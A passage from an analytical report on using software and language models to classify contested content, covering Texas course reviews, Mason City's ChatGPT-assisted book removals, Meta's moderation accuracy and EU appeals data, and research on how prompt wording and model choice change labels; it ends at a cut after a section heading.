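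Bright, three other professors and the AAUP sued the system's regents in August 2026. They argue that the rule violates the First Amendment and is too vague for professors to know what they may teach (Priest, 2026, *Texas A&M sued over teaching limits on race, gender*). They want the judge to reinstate the cancelled courses. The judge had not ruled by early September.

### Rewriting the description at Texas State

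Texas State University, which belongs to another system, gave its faculty written criteria in an October 2025 guide, *Value Neutral Instruction and the Curriculum*. The guide lists words to avoid in course titles, such as "dismantling", "decolonizing", "challenging" and "liberation", and offers replacements. For example, "Dismantling Systemic Racism in Healthcare" could become "Race, Medicine, and Public Health in America". The guide also says that neutrality "concerns how we teach, not what we teach", and that professors may share their own views and cover any subject.

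The university began with 280 courses, but it had not judged all of them to be biased. Texas State University's *Institutional Curricular Review Process* (2025) breaks down the total:

| Courses | Why they were in the first phase |
|---|---|
| 107 | Recommended after "content analysis", with emphasis on spring 2026 courses |
| 63 | Also recommended, but not on the spring 2026 schedule |
| 110 | The whole general education core |

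So officials had picked out at most 170 courses, and some of those may have been "special topics" courses with irregular paperwork. The analysis covered titles and descriptions. A university spokesman would not tell the Tribune how staff had flagged courses, so it is unclear whether they used software. The liberal arts courses singled out included "Freedom in America", "Southwest in Film" and "Chinese-English Translation". None of these titles contains a word from the guide's list.

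Administrators then gave professors a prompt to paste into an AI writing assistant along with their course materials. The assistant was to find language that signalled advocacy, "prescriptive conclusions" or "ideological commitments", and write three alternative versions without it. Professors could see the working definition, compare it with the guide and reject the suggestions. Nobody at A&M could do this with search terms shared by phone. But a revised course still had to pass through a department chair, a dean and three more administrators, ending with the provost. The process document includes no appeal, and a course that fell short would be dropped from the 2026–27 catalogue.

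The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group that has sued Texas universities, assessed the guide fairly sympathetically in *Texas State’s ‘value neutral instruction’ walks a fine (and risky) line*. FIRE approved of the guide's warnings against learning outcomes such as "students will recognize their privilege", reasoning that professors should not grade students on their beliefs. It objected to the word list as micromanagement that could make faculty afraid to speak freely. Scott Yenor, a conservative scholar, told Texas Scorecard that he found value neutrality "difficult to embrace" as an idea but thought removing activism was a worthy goal.

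If a professor rewrites only the description and teaches the course as before, the course will pass the review but the catalogue will be less accurate. A title like "Dismantling Systemic Racism in Healthcare" is useful to a student who wants to avoid such a class. A&M officials had justified their audit as a way to ensure that students got what the catalogue described, and a prompt that removes signs of a professor's approach works against that aim. The review does more good where professors also change what they grade, as the guide asks them to. Texas State does not appear to have published how many courses it revised or dropped, so there is no way to tell which kind of change was more common.

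### Nineteen books in Mason City

Iowa's Senate File 496, which Governor Kim Reynolds signed in May 2023, requires school library books to be age-appropriate and forbids any that describe or show a sex act. The ban on sex acts is much narrower than criteria such as "DEI" or "gender ideology". State law defines a sex act, and someone who has read a book can usually tell whether it describes one.

Reading the books was difficult for the Mason City Community School District, which had about 3,500 students, nine school libraries and hundreds of classroom collections. The state education department had given no guidance. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent for curriculum, and her colleagues compiled lists of commonly challenged books. They dropped titles that people had challenged for reasons other than sexual content, and then those that the district's libraries did not own. This left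 40 to 50 books. They asked ChatGPT whether each one contained a description of a sex act.

The answer was yes for 19 books. *19 books pulled from Mason City school libraries* (Schmidt, 2023) lists them, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner* and Buzz Bissinger's *Friday Night Lights*, an account of high school football in Texas. Bissinger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that his book "depicts no sexual acts whatsoever".

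Bissinger was right, and the method made this kind of mistake likely. The officials gave ChatGPT the title of each book and not its text, so the answer depended on what the model had learned in training. For a famous novel, that may include long passages. For other books, it may be mostly reviews, summaries, and lists of books that parents have challenged over sex, which is the kind of list the district had started from. A model that associates a title with such complaints can answer yes without any information about the text itself.

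In an essay for *The New York Times*, Exman described how the staff checked the 19 titles against two websites that review books for parents, and read or reread several of them. They found that ChatGPT had wrongly flagged three: Sherman Alexie's *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian*, Lois Duncan's *Killing Mr. Griffin* and *Friday Night Lights*. The district kept these and removed the other 16. Precision was 84%, compared with the IRS's 69%, although high precision is easier to achieve when at least a third of the shortlisted books meet the criterion, as they did here. Recall is unknown because Exman mentions no similar check on the books that ChatGPT cleared, and the district never asked about books that nobody had challenged.

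One human check had already failed to catch the three errors. Exman told reporters that a teacher librarian had looked over the list of 19 and that none of the titles surprised her. This tested only whether the flags were plausible, and a wrong flag on a frequently challenged book is quite plausible. *Friday Night Lights* was reinstated because Exman took the worn copy off the shelf and read it.

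### Asking again

For *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023), Popular Science journalists asked ChatGPT whether any of the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes". The chatbot put only four in a category for explicit or sexual content, six under mature themes that were not necessarily explicit, and nine under mature themes with little or no explicit sexual content. Two further answers about *The Kite Runner* contradicted each other, with one describing little to no explicit content and the other confirming that the novel describes a sexual assault.

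This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because the journalists asked a different question, and asked it about all the titles at once instead of one at a time. A book can describe a sex act without being explicit. The contradiction over *The Kite Runner* is harder to excuse, since the law either covers the novel or doesn't. If the district had used the journalists' wording and removed only the four explicit titles, it would have missed at least 12 of the 16 books that its staff judged to break the law. In controlled studies, covered in a later section, small differences in a prompt also produce different labels.

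Exman wanted "a defensible process" that took little time, and did not claim that ChatGPT was reliable. She thought the question about sex acts was more objective than the one about age, and argued that the district had used AI to keep books. Under the law, educators face penalties for leaving a forbidden book on the shelf but not for removing a harmless one. Some other districts had told teachers to take out every book they had not read or could not fully remember, and one of Exman's former students had emptied three of five classroom bookcases. Mason City kept more than 30 doubtful titles. Using ChatGPT probably led to fewer wrongly removed books than those districts' approach, though a librarian with a few weeks to read the books would also have reduced the number.

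Exman recalled that each of ChatGPT's answers was a "Yes, but", followed by a remark about the scene's literary value or context. The staff ignored these remarks because the law makes no exception for either. Natasha Lennard argued in The Intercept (2023) that Republicans, not AI, were banning the books. This is correct for *Beloved* and the other 15, which a perfect classifier would also have flagged, but the three books that were returned had been removed because of the software's errors.

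### The Iowa law in court

Publishers, authors and teachers sued over the book provision, and federal judge Stephen Locher blocked it in December 2023. In his order, quoted in FIRE's *Penguin Random House LLC v. Robbins*, he called the law "incredibly broad" and noted that schools had removed hundreds of books. Iowa Public Radio (2024) reported that some of these books returned to the shelves. In August 2024, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit lifted the injunction and sent the case back. Locher blocked the provision again in 2025.

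On 6 April 2026 the appeals court overruled him a second time. The panel unanimously found that the challenge was unlikely to succeed, in an opinion by Judge Ralph Erickson (2026). According to Little Village (2026), an Iowa magazine, the judges cited a 2025 decision by the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas. The Fifth Circuit had held by ten votes to seven that a public library's choice of books is the government's own speech, which leaves readers little ground to object when officials remove a book, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The Supreme Court had considered school libraries decades earlier but reached no majority on the point.

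Iowa can now enforce the law while the lawsuits continue. A lawyer for Lambda Legal, which represents students in a companion case, told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that the ruling was "a setback, but it is not the end of this fight".

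## What content moderation on social platforms has shown

Social platforms have used software for years to enforce rules on matters such as hatred and bullying, where people disagree about what the rule covers. They work at a much larger scale than Mason City, whose staff put fewer than 50 titles to ChatGPT. In the first half of 2025, Facebook took down 23.8 million posts and other items in the European Union alone, and software removed 19.3 million of them, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Platforms also publish far more about their mistakes than the agencies described so far, partly because EU law requires it.

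### From a written rule to a removed post

Moderation starts with a written policy, such as the Community Standards that Meta publishes for Facebook and Instagram. Human reviewers check posts against the policy and record which rule each violating post breaks. Engineers use thousands of these judgments to train a model that estimates how likely a new post is to break a given rule.

A platform has to set thresholds to turn that estimate into an action. In an invented example, it removes a post automatically if the post scores 0.95 or more, sends it to a reviewer if it scores between 0.7 and 0.95, and otherwise leaves it up. If the platform raises the upper threshold, it removes fewer innocent posts automatically, but it either misses more violations or gives its reviewers more work. Meta sorts its reviewers' queue by how severe the suspected violation is, how fast the post is spreading and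 how likely it is to break a rule.

Meta also uses software that compares new posts with a database of items Meta has already judged to break its rules, and typically removes the copies. This is quick and usually reliable, but one wrong entry in the database can lead to the removal of every copy of a picture that broke no rules. Meta rechecks an entry if the appeals against it look abnormal.

Before Meta fully launches a new tool, it runs the tool on current posts, only logging what it would have done, and reviewers check the results. Texas A&M's tests of its prompts are the nearest equivalent among the government cases, but the university has not published the results.

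When Meta removes a post, the user can ask for a second review. If Meta stands by its decision, the user may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on difficult cases, or, in the EU, to an independent dispute settlement body.

Meta automates some rules much more than others. These are its EU figures for Facebook in the first half of 2025:

| Rule | Removals | Share removed by software | Share of complaints that led to restoration |
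|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 0.5 million | 71% | 41% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All rules, including others | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

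Software removed nearly all the spam but only about one in seven of the bullying posts. Whether a remark is bullying often depends on who is talking to whom, and a model may not be able to tell that from the post. So the company with perhaps the most experience of automated enforcement still leaves much of the work to people where context matters most. The high figure for dangerous organisations is probably due partly to software matching new posts to known propaganda, because supporters repost the same material.

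The case for automation on this scale is strong. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and Meta has about 40,000 people working on safety and security. Even 100 billion items would come to 2.5 million per person. Software can also act before many people have seen a post, and it spares staff some of the worst material. In the same six months, it removed about 291,000 of the 378,000 Facebook items that Meta took down in the EU for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. Meta pays for round-the-clock psychological support for its reviewers, which suggests how distressing the work can be.

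### Meta's count of its own mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it had been removing too much content. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, blamed the practice of automatically scanning for every kind of violation. Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That estimate, which excluded large spam attacks, implies a precision of 80% to 90%.

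Meta decided to scan proactively for illegal and severe violations and to rely more on users' reports for the rest. It also loosened some of its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission of error. EFF (2025) added that some of the reported mistakes had suppressed LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would extend its lighter moderation beyond current political topics.

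Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. It had switched off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that by the summer Meta had cut US mistakes by more than 75% on a weekly basis. Meta published its first worldwide precision figures in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put them at about 91% and 92%, respectively.

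These numbers are consistent only if Meta was removing far less. Precision of about 90% is no better than the top of the range Meta had estimated for December 2024, so more accurate removals can't be the main reason mistakes fell by 75%. The comparison is rough, because the 75% is for the United States and the precision figures are worldwide. Removals for hateful conduct did fall, according to EMARKETER, from 7.4 million items in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, although some of that drop must reflect the looser rules.

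Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta still wrongly removed more than 36.5 million posts on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta emphasized that this was less than 0.1% of everything people had posted. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone whose post was removed will care more that one in ten removals was a mistake.

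Meta's method for measuring precision is simple enough for any agency to copy. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff sample removed items and label each as a real violation or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles disagreements.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision separately for different kinds of violation before adding up the mistakes. But the 91% and 92% are averages, so they give readers almost no information about the contested categories. Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025, over a hundred times the number for hateful conduct. If every hateful-conduct removal had been wrong, the overall precision would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

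When platforms remove less content, they also miss more violations. Meta found only small increases in early 2025. Bullying, for instance, rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. A 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, reported a much larger increase in violent rhetoric and hate speech directed at US elected officials. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covered its findings. Both may be right, since a sharp rise in abuse of a few hundred politicians would barely register as a share of all views. Meta's figures also exclude posts that its new rules allow.

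### What a reversal on appeal measures

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users a reason for each removal, hear their complaints, and publish figures on their moderation. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, and 1% concerned content reported as illegal.

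The share of complaints that succeed cannot be read as the error rate for all removals, because most people whose posts are removed do not complain. Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about its 23.8 million EU removals in the first half of 2025 and restored 786,000 items, which is 35% of the complaints but only 3.3% of the removals. The error rate would be about 3% if everyone who stayed silent had really broken a rule, and 35% if the silent users had been wronged as often as those who complained. Appeals data are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth. Meta estimates from sampling that roughly one in ten removals worldwide is wrongful, which suggests a figure in between.

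Not every reversal corrects an error. A seller may get a listing back by sending in a missing document, for example. Kieran Maynard tallied the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 in a personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The reversal rate was 39% overall, but 94% for the clothing retailer SHEIN and below 10% for YouTube. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which may deter some users from complaining. Differences this large probably reflect the type of business and how it handles complaints more than the accuracy of its software.

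Facebook's low reversal rate for hateful conduct, 12%, needs the same caution. The original decisions may have been good, but the second reviewer works for the same company and applies the same reading of the rule. When the rule is loosely worded, that reading can support many different answers.

Independent reviewers agreed with the platforms less often. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the settlement bodies that EU users can turn to if a platform rejects their complaint, and its reviewers judge whether the platform followed its own policies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes, mostly about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reviewers disagreed with 35 of the 77 hate-speech removals they examined (45%). They disagreed more often when a platform had left up a post reported as hate speech, in 70% of more than 1,400 cases. Those posts were not typical, because, according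 to Courthouse News, campaign groups sent in large batches of racist and antisemitic content that platforms had declined to remove, and presumably chose clear examples.

How often users win depends heavily on how one counts cases in which the platform did not cooperate. The Appeals Centre made about 10,300 decisions, but in 72% of them the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the user won by default. Users won 59% of the cases that were reviewed, and 88% if the defaults are included. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of all out-of-court disputes decided in late 2025, and was unsure whether the cases were stronger or the platforms had reviewed their own decisions too leniently. Defaults are a likelier explanation for much of that loss rate.

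Platforms must also send a short record of each removal to a public EU database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million of these records, from eight platforms, with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The two sources often disagreed. YouTube reported about 30 million removals of user content under its own terms, but the database held only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no records as fully automated.

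Facebook reported that its moderation software had an accuracy of 100% (after rounding) and a recall of 52%, meaning it missed about half of the violations. Accuracy can be this high despite the missed violations because violations are so rare that software that flagged nothing would also score close to 100%. YouTube reported 99% accuracy on user content with a recall of 0.15%, which is so low that it may come from an unusual definition or a reporting mistake.

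### Arabic, Hebrew and African American English

Software can also work much worse for one group of users than its average performance suggests. In 2022 Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy hired by Meta, reviewed the company's conduct during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021 and concluded that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little content inciting violence. According to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, Meta's software had proactively detected potentially violating posts at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew.

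A higher detection rate for Arabic posts does not prove bias by itself, because more of them might have broken the rules. However, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so the same threat had a different chance of removal in each language. The Guardian article *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, archived by News Sniffer, reports that Meta launched a Hebrew classifier in response. BSR's reviewers found no evidence that the bias was intentional.

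Human review also failed. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. The Intercept (2022) reported that wrongful removals also left "false" strikes on users' accounts, which reduced how many people saw their other posts. Meta (2025) published its final update on carrying out BSR's recommendations more than three years after BSR made them.

Maarten Sap and colleagues had already found one way such errors arise, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). In several widely used collections of tweets that people had rated for offensiveness, they found that raters were more likely to mark a tweet as toxic if it contained features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Models that the researchers trained on these ratings learned this pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they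 were written in the dialect or by users who identified themselves as African American.

In this case the software had learned the reference labels accurately, but the labels were wrong. Sap and colleagues also showed that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), a later study by Sap and other colleagues, found that more conservative raters were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Someone scoring a classifier for a political category would therefore want to know who wrote the reference labels.

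EU law now requires the largest platforms to report indicators of accuracy for each official EU language. Of the eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' comparison, only Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 languages. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored 5.9% of the items that software had acted on in Slovenian, 10.7% in English and 24.7% in Maltese. Some of the gap may come from differences in how readily people appeal or what they post about. Even full compliance would not show how accurate moderation is for the two groups in the studies, because Arabic is not an official EU language and African American English would be counted as English.

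### Models that read the rules

Older classifiers learn from labelled posts and never process the written policy. If the company changes a rule, reviewers have to label new examples before engineers can retrain the classifier. A language model can take the text of a rule and a post as input and output whether the post breaks the rule.

*Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes OpenAI's method for testing and refining moderation rules. An expert writes a rule and labels a small set of examples. The model then labels the same examples using the rule but not the expert's labels. Where the labels differ, the expert asks the model for its reasoning, looks for an ambiguity in the wording, rewrites the rule and tries again. OpenAI expected this to cut the time needed to introduce a new rule from months to hours. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can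 download and use with their own policy.

Meta has moved in the same direction, although it trains its models on the Community Standards rather than having them read the current text each time. In 2025 it reported that these models were beginning to do better than people in some policy areas, and that it was using them to take harmless posts out of reviewers' queues. By March 2026 it was deploying more advanced systems. In early tests, these found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, with over 60% fewer errors, according to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch story. Meta also credits language models with a drop in nudity on Facebook between late 2025 and mid-2026. Its models also did well on celebrity impersonation, but that and sexual solicitation are fairly concrete categories, so these gains may not carry over to "hateful conduct".

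The main change is in who defines the category. When a classifier is trained on human labels, hundreds of reviewers shape the category through their labeling, whatever the policy's writers intended. If a language model applies the written policy directly, a change of wording takes effect at once, and an outsider with the text and access to the same model can test it. A vague phrase also takes effect at once, on every post, and the model fills in whatever the text leaves out. The next section covers tests of how consistently models do this.

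Fox's prompt at the NEH was a version of this method without the rule. He also had the data for OpenAI's comparison, since the agency's staff had already rated every grant. But where the model's label differed from the staff's rating, he counted the grant as DEI without reconsidering what "DEI" was supposed to mean.

Expert labels are still needed to check the model, and Meta may have fewer people to write them. Social Media Today found that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the company's next report. Meta also announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would use AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models remove posts and help score the removals, they may make the same mistakes, which would then not show up in the figures. Meta says people will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against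 disabled accounts.

### What government can and cannot borrow

The argument that there is too much material for people to read mostly does not apply to public administration. No workforce could read everything on Facebook, but one person could have read DOGE's 1,162 grant descriptions in about 19 hours, and Texas A&M reviewed some 5,400 syllabi. Agencies that handle tens of thousands of applications have a better case for automation, but it is still much weaker than Meta's.

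Agencies can use the same quality checks as platforms, and the checks would be easier for an agency because it has fewer items. It could run a classifier in log-only mode before acting on its flags, have two people label a few hundred items without seeing the classifier's results, and publish precision separately for each category. It could also sample the unflagged items, as TIGTA did, to find out what the classifier had missed.

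US law gives private platforms much more freedom than government agencies to favour some opinions over others. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a platform's choices about which posts to show as generally its own protected expression. Meta can therefore write rules that name particular movements, as it did in March 2026 when it announced that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content that appeared together with signs of a threat. The IRS, by contrast, apologised and reached a settlement after it picked out groups by the name "Tea Party", and Judge McMahon found that DOGE violated the First Amendment by selecting grants by viewpoint.

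The state can also do people more harm than a platform can. Someone whom Facebook bans can post elsewhere, with some loss, but a student can get a US visa only from the State Department. Facebook and Instagram decide half of users' complaints within 0.9 hours and can restore a wrongly removed post, though perhaps too late for it to matter. Money for a cancelled grant may return only after a lawsuit, by which time the staff may have found other jobs.

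Yet Facebook users in the EU have some protections that the NEH's grantees lacked. Virkkunen (2026), an executive vice-president of the European Commission, listed clear explanations and robust appeals among the DSA's safeguards against removing too much lawful content. But according to Weatherbed in The Verge, the Commission's preliminary view is that Meta has put confusing obstacles in the way of users who want to challenge a decision. Still, a user can start from a published rule and a stated reason, whereas the letters to the NEH's grantees did not mention DEI.

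Governments can also have platforms enforce their rules. In the second half of 2024, Meta restricted more than 84 million items in Indonesia, many of them automatically, to comply with the country's rules on gambling content. Gambling is a fairly clear category, but the same system would work for a political one. The government would choose the criterion, and Meta's software would identify the posts that met it.

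## What tests show about language models as classifiers

Of the officials in these cases who used a language model, only those in Mason City appear to have published a check of its answers, and they checked only the books that ChatGPT had flagged. Researchers have tested models far more thoroughly, but mostly on news reports, speeches and social media posts rather than grants or syllabi. The error rates they found therefore do not apply directly to government, though the causes of the errors probably do.

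### Agreement with trained readers

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no category from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each category. All three, who were doctoral students, labelled the texts independently, using the same written instructions as 13 models. The models ranged in age from Mistral 7B, from 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

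They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters when a category is rare. If two readers each mark 10 of 100 grants as DEI but have only 5 in common, they agree on 90 of the 100, yet alpha is only about 0.45. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat 0.67 as a minimum. The three students reached 0.67 on only three of the 14 categories. Five of the 14 show the range:

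| Category | Share of labels on which two students agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 99% | 0.87 |
| Taxes | 93% | 0.75 |
| Gun control | 72% | 0.41 |
| Western dysfunction | 89% | 0.39 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53% | −0.02 |

The models agreed with the students more on the categories where the students agreed more with each other. On the seven categories with better human agreement, agreement among the students averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models 0.29 to 0.44. Models also did well with a detailed rulebook that sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. Agreement with the original labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5, 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46 for the students.

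A recent model was therefore about as good a second reader as another doctoral student. This is a low bar, because the students had not trained together or discussed hard cases. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li 2026) gives an example of what training adds. In a study of whether politicians claim credit for the results of EU summits, coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision of the rules. Independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43. The original team had evidently settled some questions in conversation without writing down the answers, and a model has access only to what is written down.

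### Whether the model applies the definition

*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes three ways to define a category in a prompt. The prompt can give only the category's name, add a dictionary definition, or provide a definition written for the task. Fox's prompt for the NEH grants gave only the name. A better definition would help only if the model followed it.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models follow written definitions by shuffling the definitions among labels, so that the text defining a march might appear under "rally". A model that followed the definitions would change its answers to match, but Mistral 7B mostly did not. On reports of protests, its answers matched the shuffled definitions 11% of the time and the original labels 56% of the time. On party platforms the figures were 3% and 30%, and most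 of the other answers matched neither. Training the model further on human-labelled examples made it more accurate, but mainly by strengthening its tendency to answer by the original labels.

Agencies give familiar words unusual meanings, though none would shuffle its definitions like this. A model that relied on the ordinary associations of "DEI" might flag a lecture series on Black history under Trump's 2026 order on contractors, which covers only unequal treatment. Newer models may follow definitions better. To check whether a model is relying on a category's name, Tai and Li replace the name with a code such as L001, keep the definition, and see which answers change.

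Models have particular trouble when a category depends on what a writer means by a word. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, asked eight systems, including GPT-4o, about 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed, friendly sense. No system reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that models also struggle to separate closely related rules when the difference lies in intent. Texas A&M's rule against "advocating" an ideology depends on the same kind of distinction.

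A model may also draw on knowledge from outside the text. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested models on passages written about 995 well-known people, with details either falsified or left out. The models were supposed to label only what the passage said. Of the labels that the text did not support, 98.6% were true of the real person, so a fact-check would not have caught those mistakes. A model might similarly flag a routine grant description because it names a well-known activist.

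### One text, several models

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of them hateful statements about one of 125 groups. They left hate speech undefined to measure each system's built-in standard for it. Average scores on the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

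The systems' scores differed widely for political groups. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service and 0.94 with Mistral's. For "Christians", scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. Most systems gave very low scores to positive sentences without slurs. Positive sentences about "alt-right members" scored zero with GPT-4o but 0.96 with Mistral's service, which suggests that Mistral's service was reacting to the group's name.

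The scores somewhat exaggerate the disagreement between the systems. Some scores measure confidence that a rule has been broken, while others rate the sentence on a scale, so a 0.6 from one system does not mean the same as a 0.6 from another. But the systems' yes-or-no answers also differed, and the score needed for a "yes" varied with the group being discussed. The chat models were from 2024.

More recent models agree on easy cases but can disagree on ambiguous ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale for judging whether answers to questions were correct. The combinations averaged 96.5% accuracy, but on ambiguous items, two that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. An agency could therefore find two models highly accurate on average, yet its choice between them could change the result in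 about a third of borderline cases.

Totals can also hide errors, because missed cases and false flags can cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label 500 tweets, 215 of them hateful. Zephyr flagged exactly 215, but it missed about 68 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones. Mistral flagged 60% of the harmless tweets. These models are weak by current standards, but the same cancellation can occur with any classifier, so a plausible total of flagged grants doesn't show that an agency flagged the right ones.

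### What the words "at all" do

When a yes-or-no question asks about something that comes in degrees, its wording determines the cutoff. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 100 grants, 15 are mainly about DEI, 25 mention it in passing, and 60 have no connection with it. A perfect classifier asked whether each grant promotes DEI would flag roughly the first 15. If asked whether each grant relates to DEI "at all", it would correctly flag 40, but its precision measured against the narrower criterion would be about 38%.

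In practice the drop may be worse, because a language model can produce a connection between almost any two subjects, such as inclusivity and the flap books.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how the wording of a policy's threshold affects verdicts. Five models judged 200 records of AI agents' actions under a strict and a lenient version of the same safety policy. The strict version used phrases like "any violation" where the lenient one used "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict to the lenient version changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The models were following the instruction, so the person who wrote it had decided a large share of the outcomes.

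Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which three human readers confirmed. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the text to the front changed up to 9% more verdicts than running the original prompt again. Even with the models set to be as consistent as possible, two runs of the same prompt disagreed on between 0.7% and 6.8% of the records.

Repeating the same prompt is not enough to find out whether a model's answers depend on the prompt's wording. In a gene-selection task in *When Stability Fails* (2026), some models gave nearly the same list each time a prompt was repeated, but quite different lists for two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes in wording mattered significantly more on texts that human readers had disagreed about. Texas A&M's changing counts of courses on feminism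 fit this pattern.

Other changes to a prompt often help little. When Kotte let the models reason before giving a label, Zephyr missed 20% of hateful tweets instead of 32%, but the other two models missed slightly more than before. Nakamura and colleagues found that explicit classification rules mattered much more than techniques such as assigning the model a role. A definition would therefore probably have improved Fox's prompt more than asking for reasons before the label.

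### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied what happens when researchers can pick any reasonable model and prompt. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 claims, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

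When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. When there was a real difference, some combination could hide it in 98% of cases and reverse it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, a false difference was possible in 70% of cases. A researcher who picked a combination at random would reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and about 50% of the time with the smallest.

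These figures are about statistical tests, where a few labels can change whether a result is significant, so they do not mean that a third of the labels were wrong. The best models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier. Even without a statistical test, an official who wants to report that a third of an agency's grants promote DEI can try ten prompts and publish the total from the one that comes closest. The published prompt would look reasonable. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the model and prompt in advance and disclosing every combination tried.

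Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well human readers agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. This seems to conflict with the results of Nakamura and colleagues, but Baumann's team had removed texts on which the readers disagreed, which excluded many of the cases where Nakamura's team found problems.

### Who wrote it, and what the user wants

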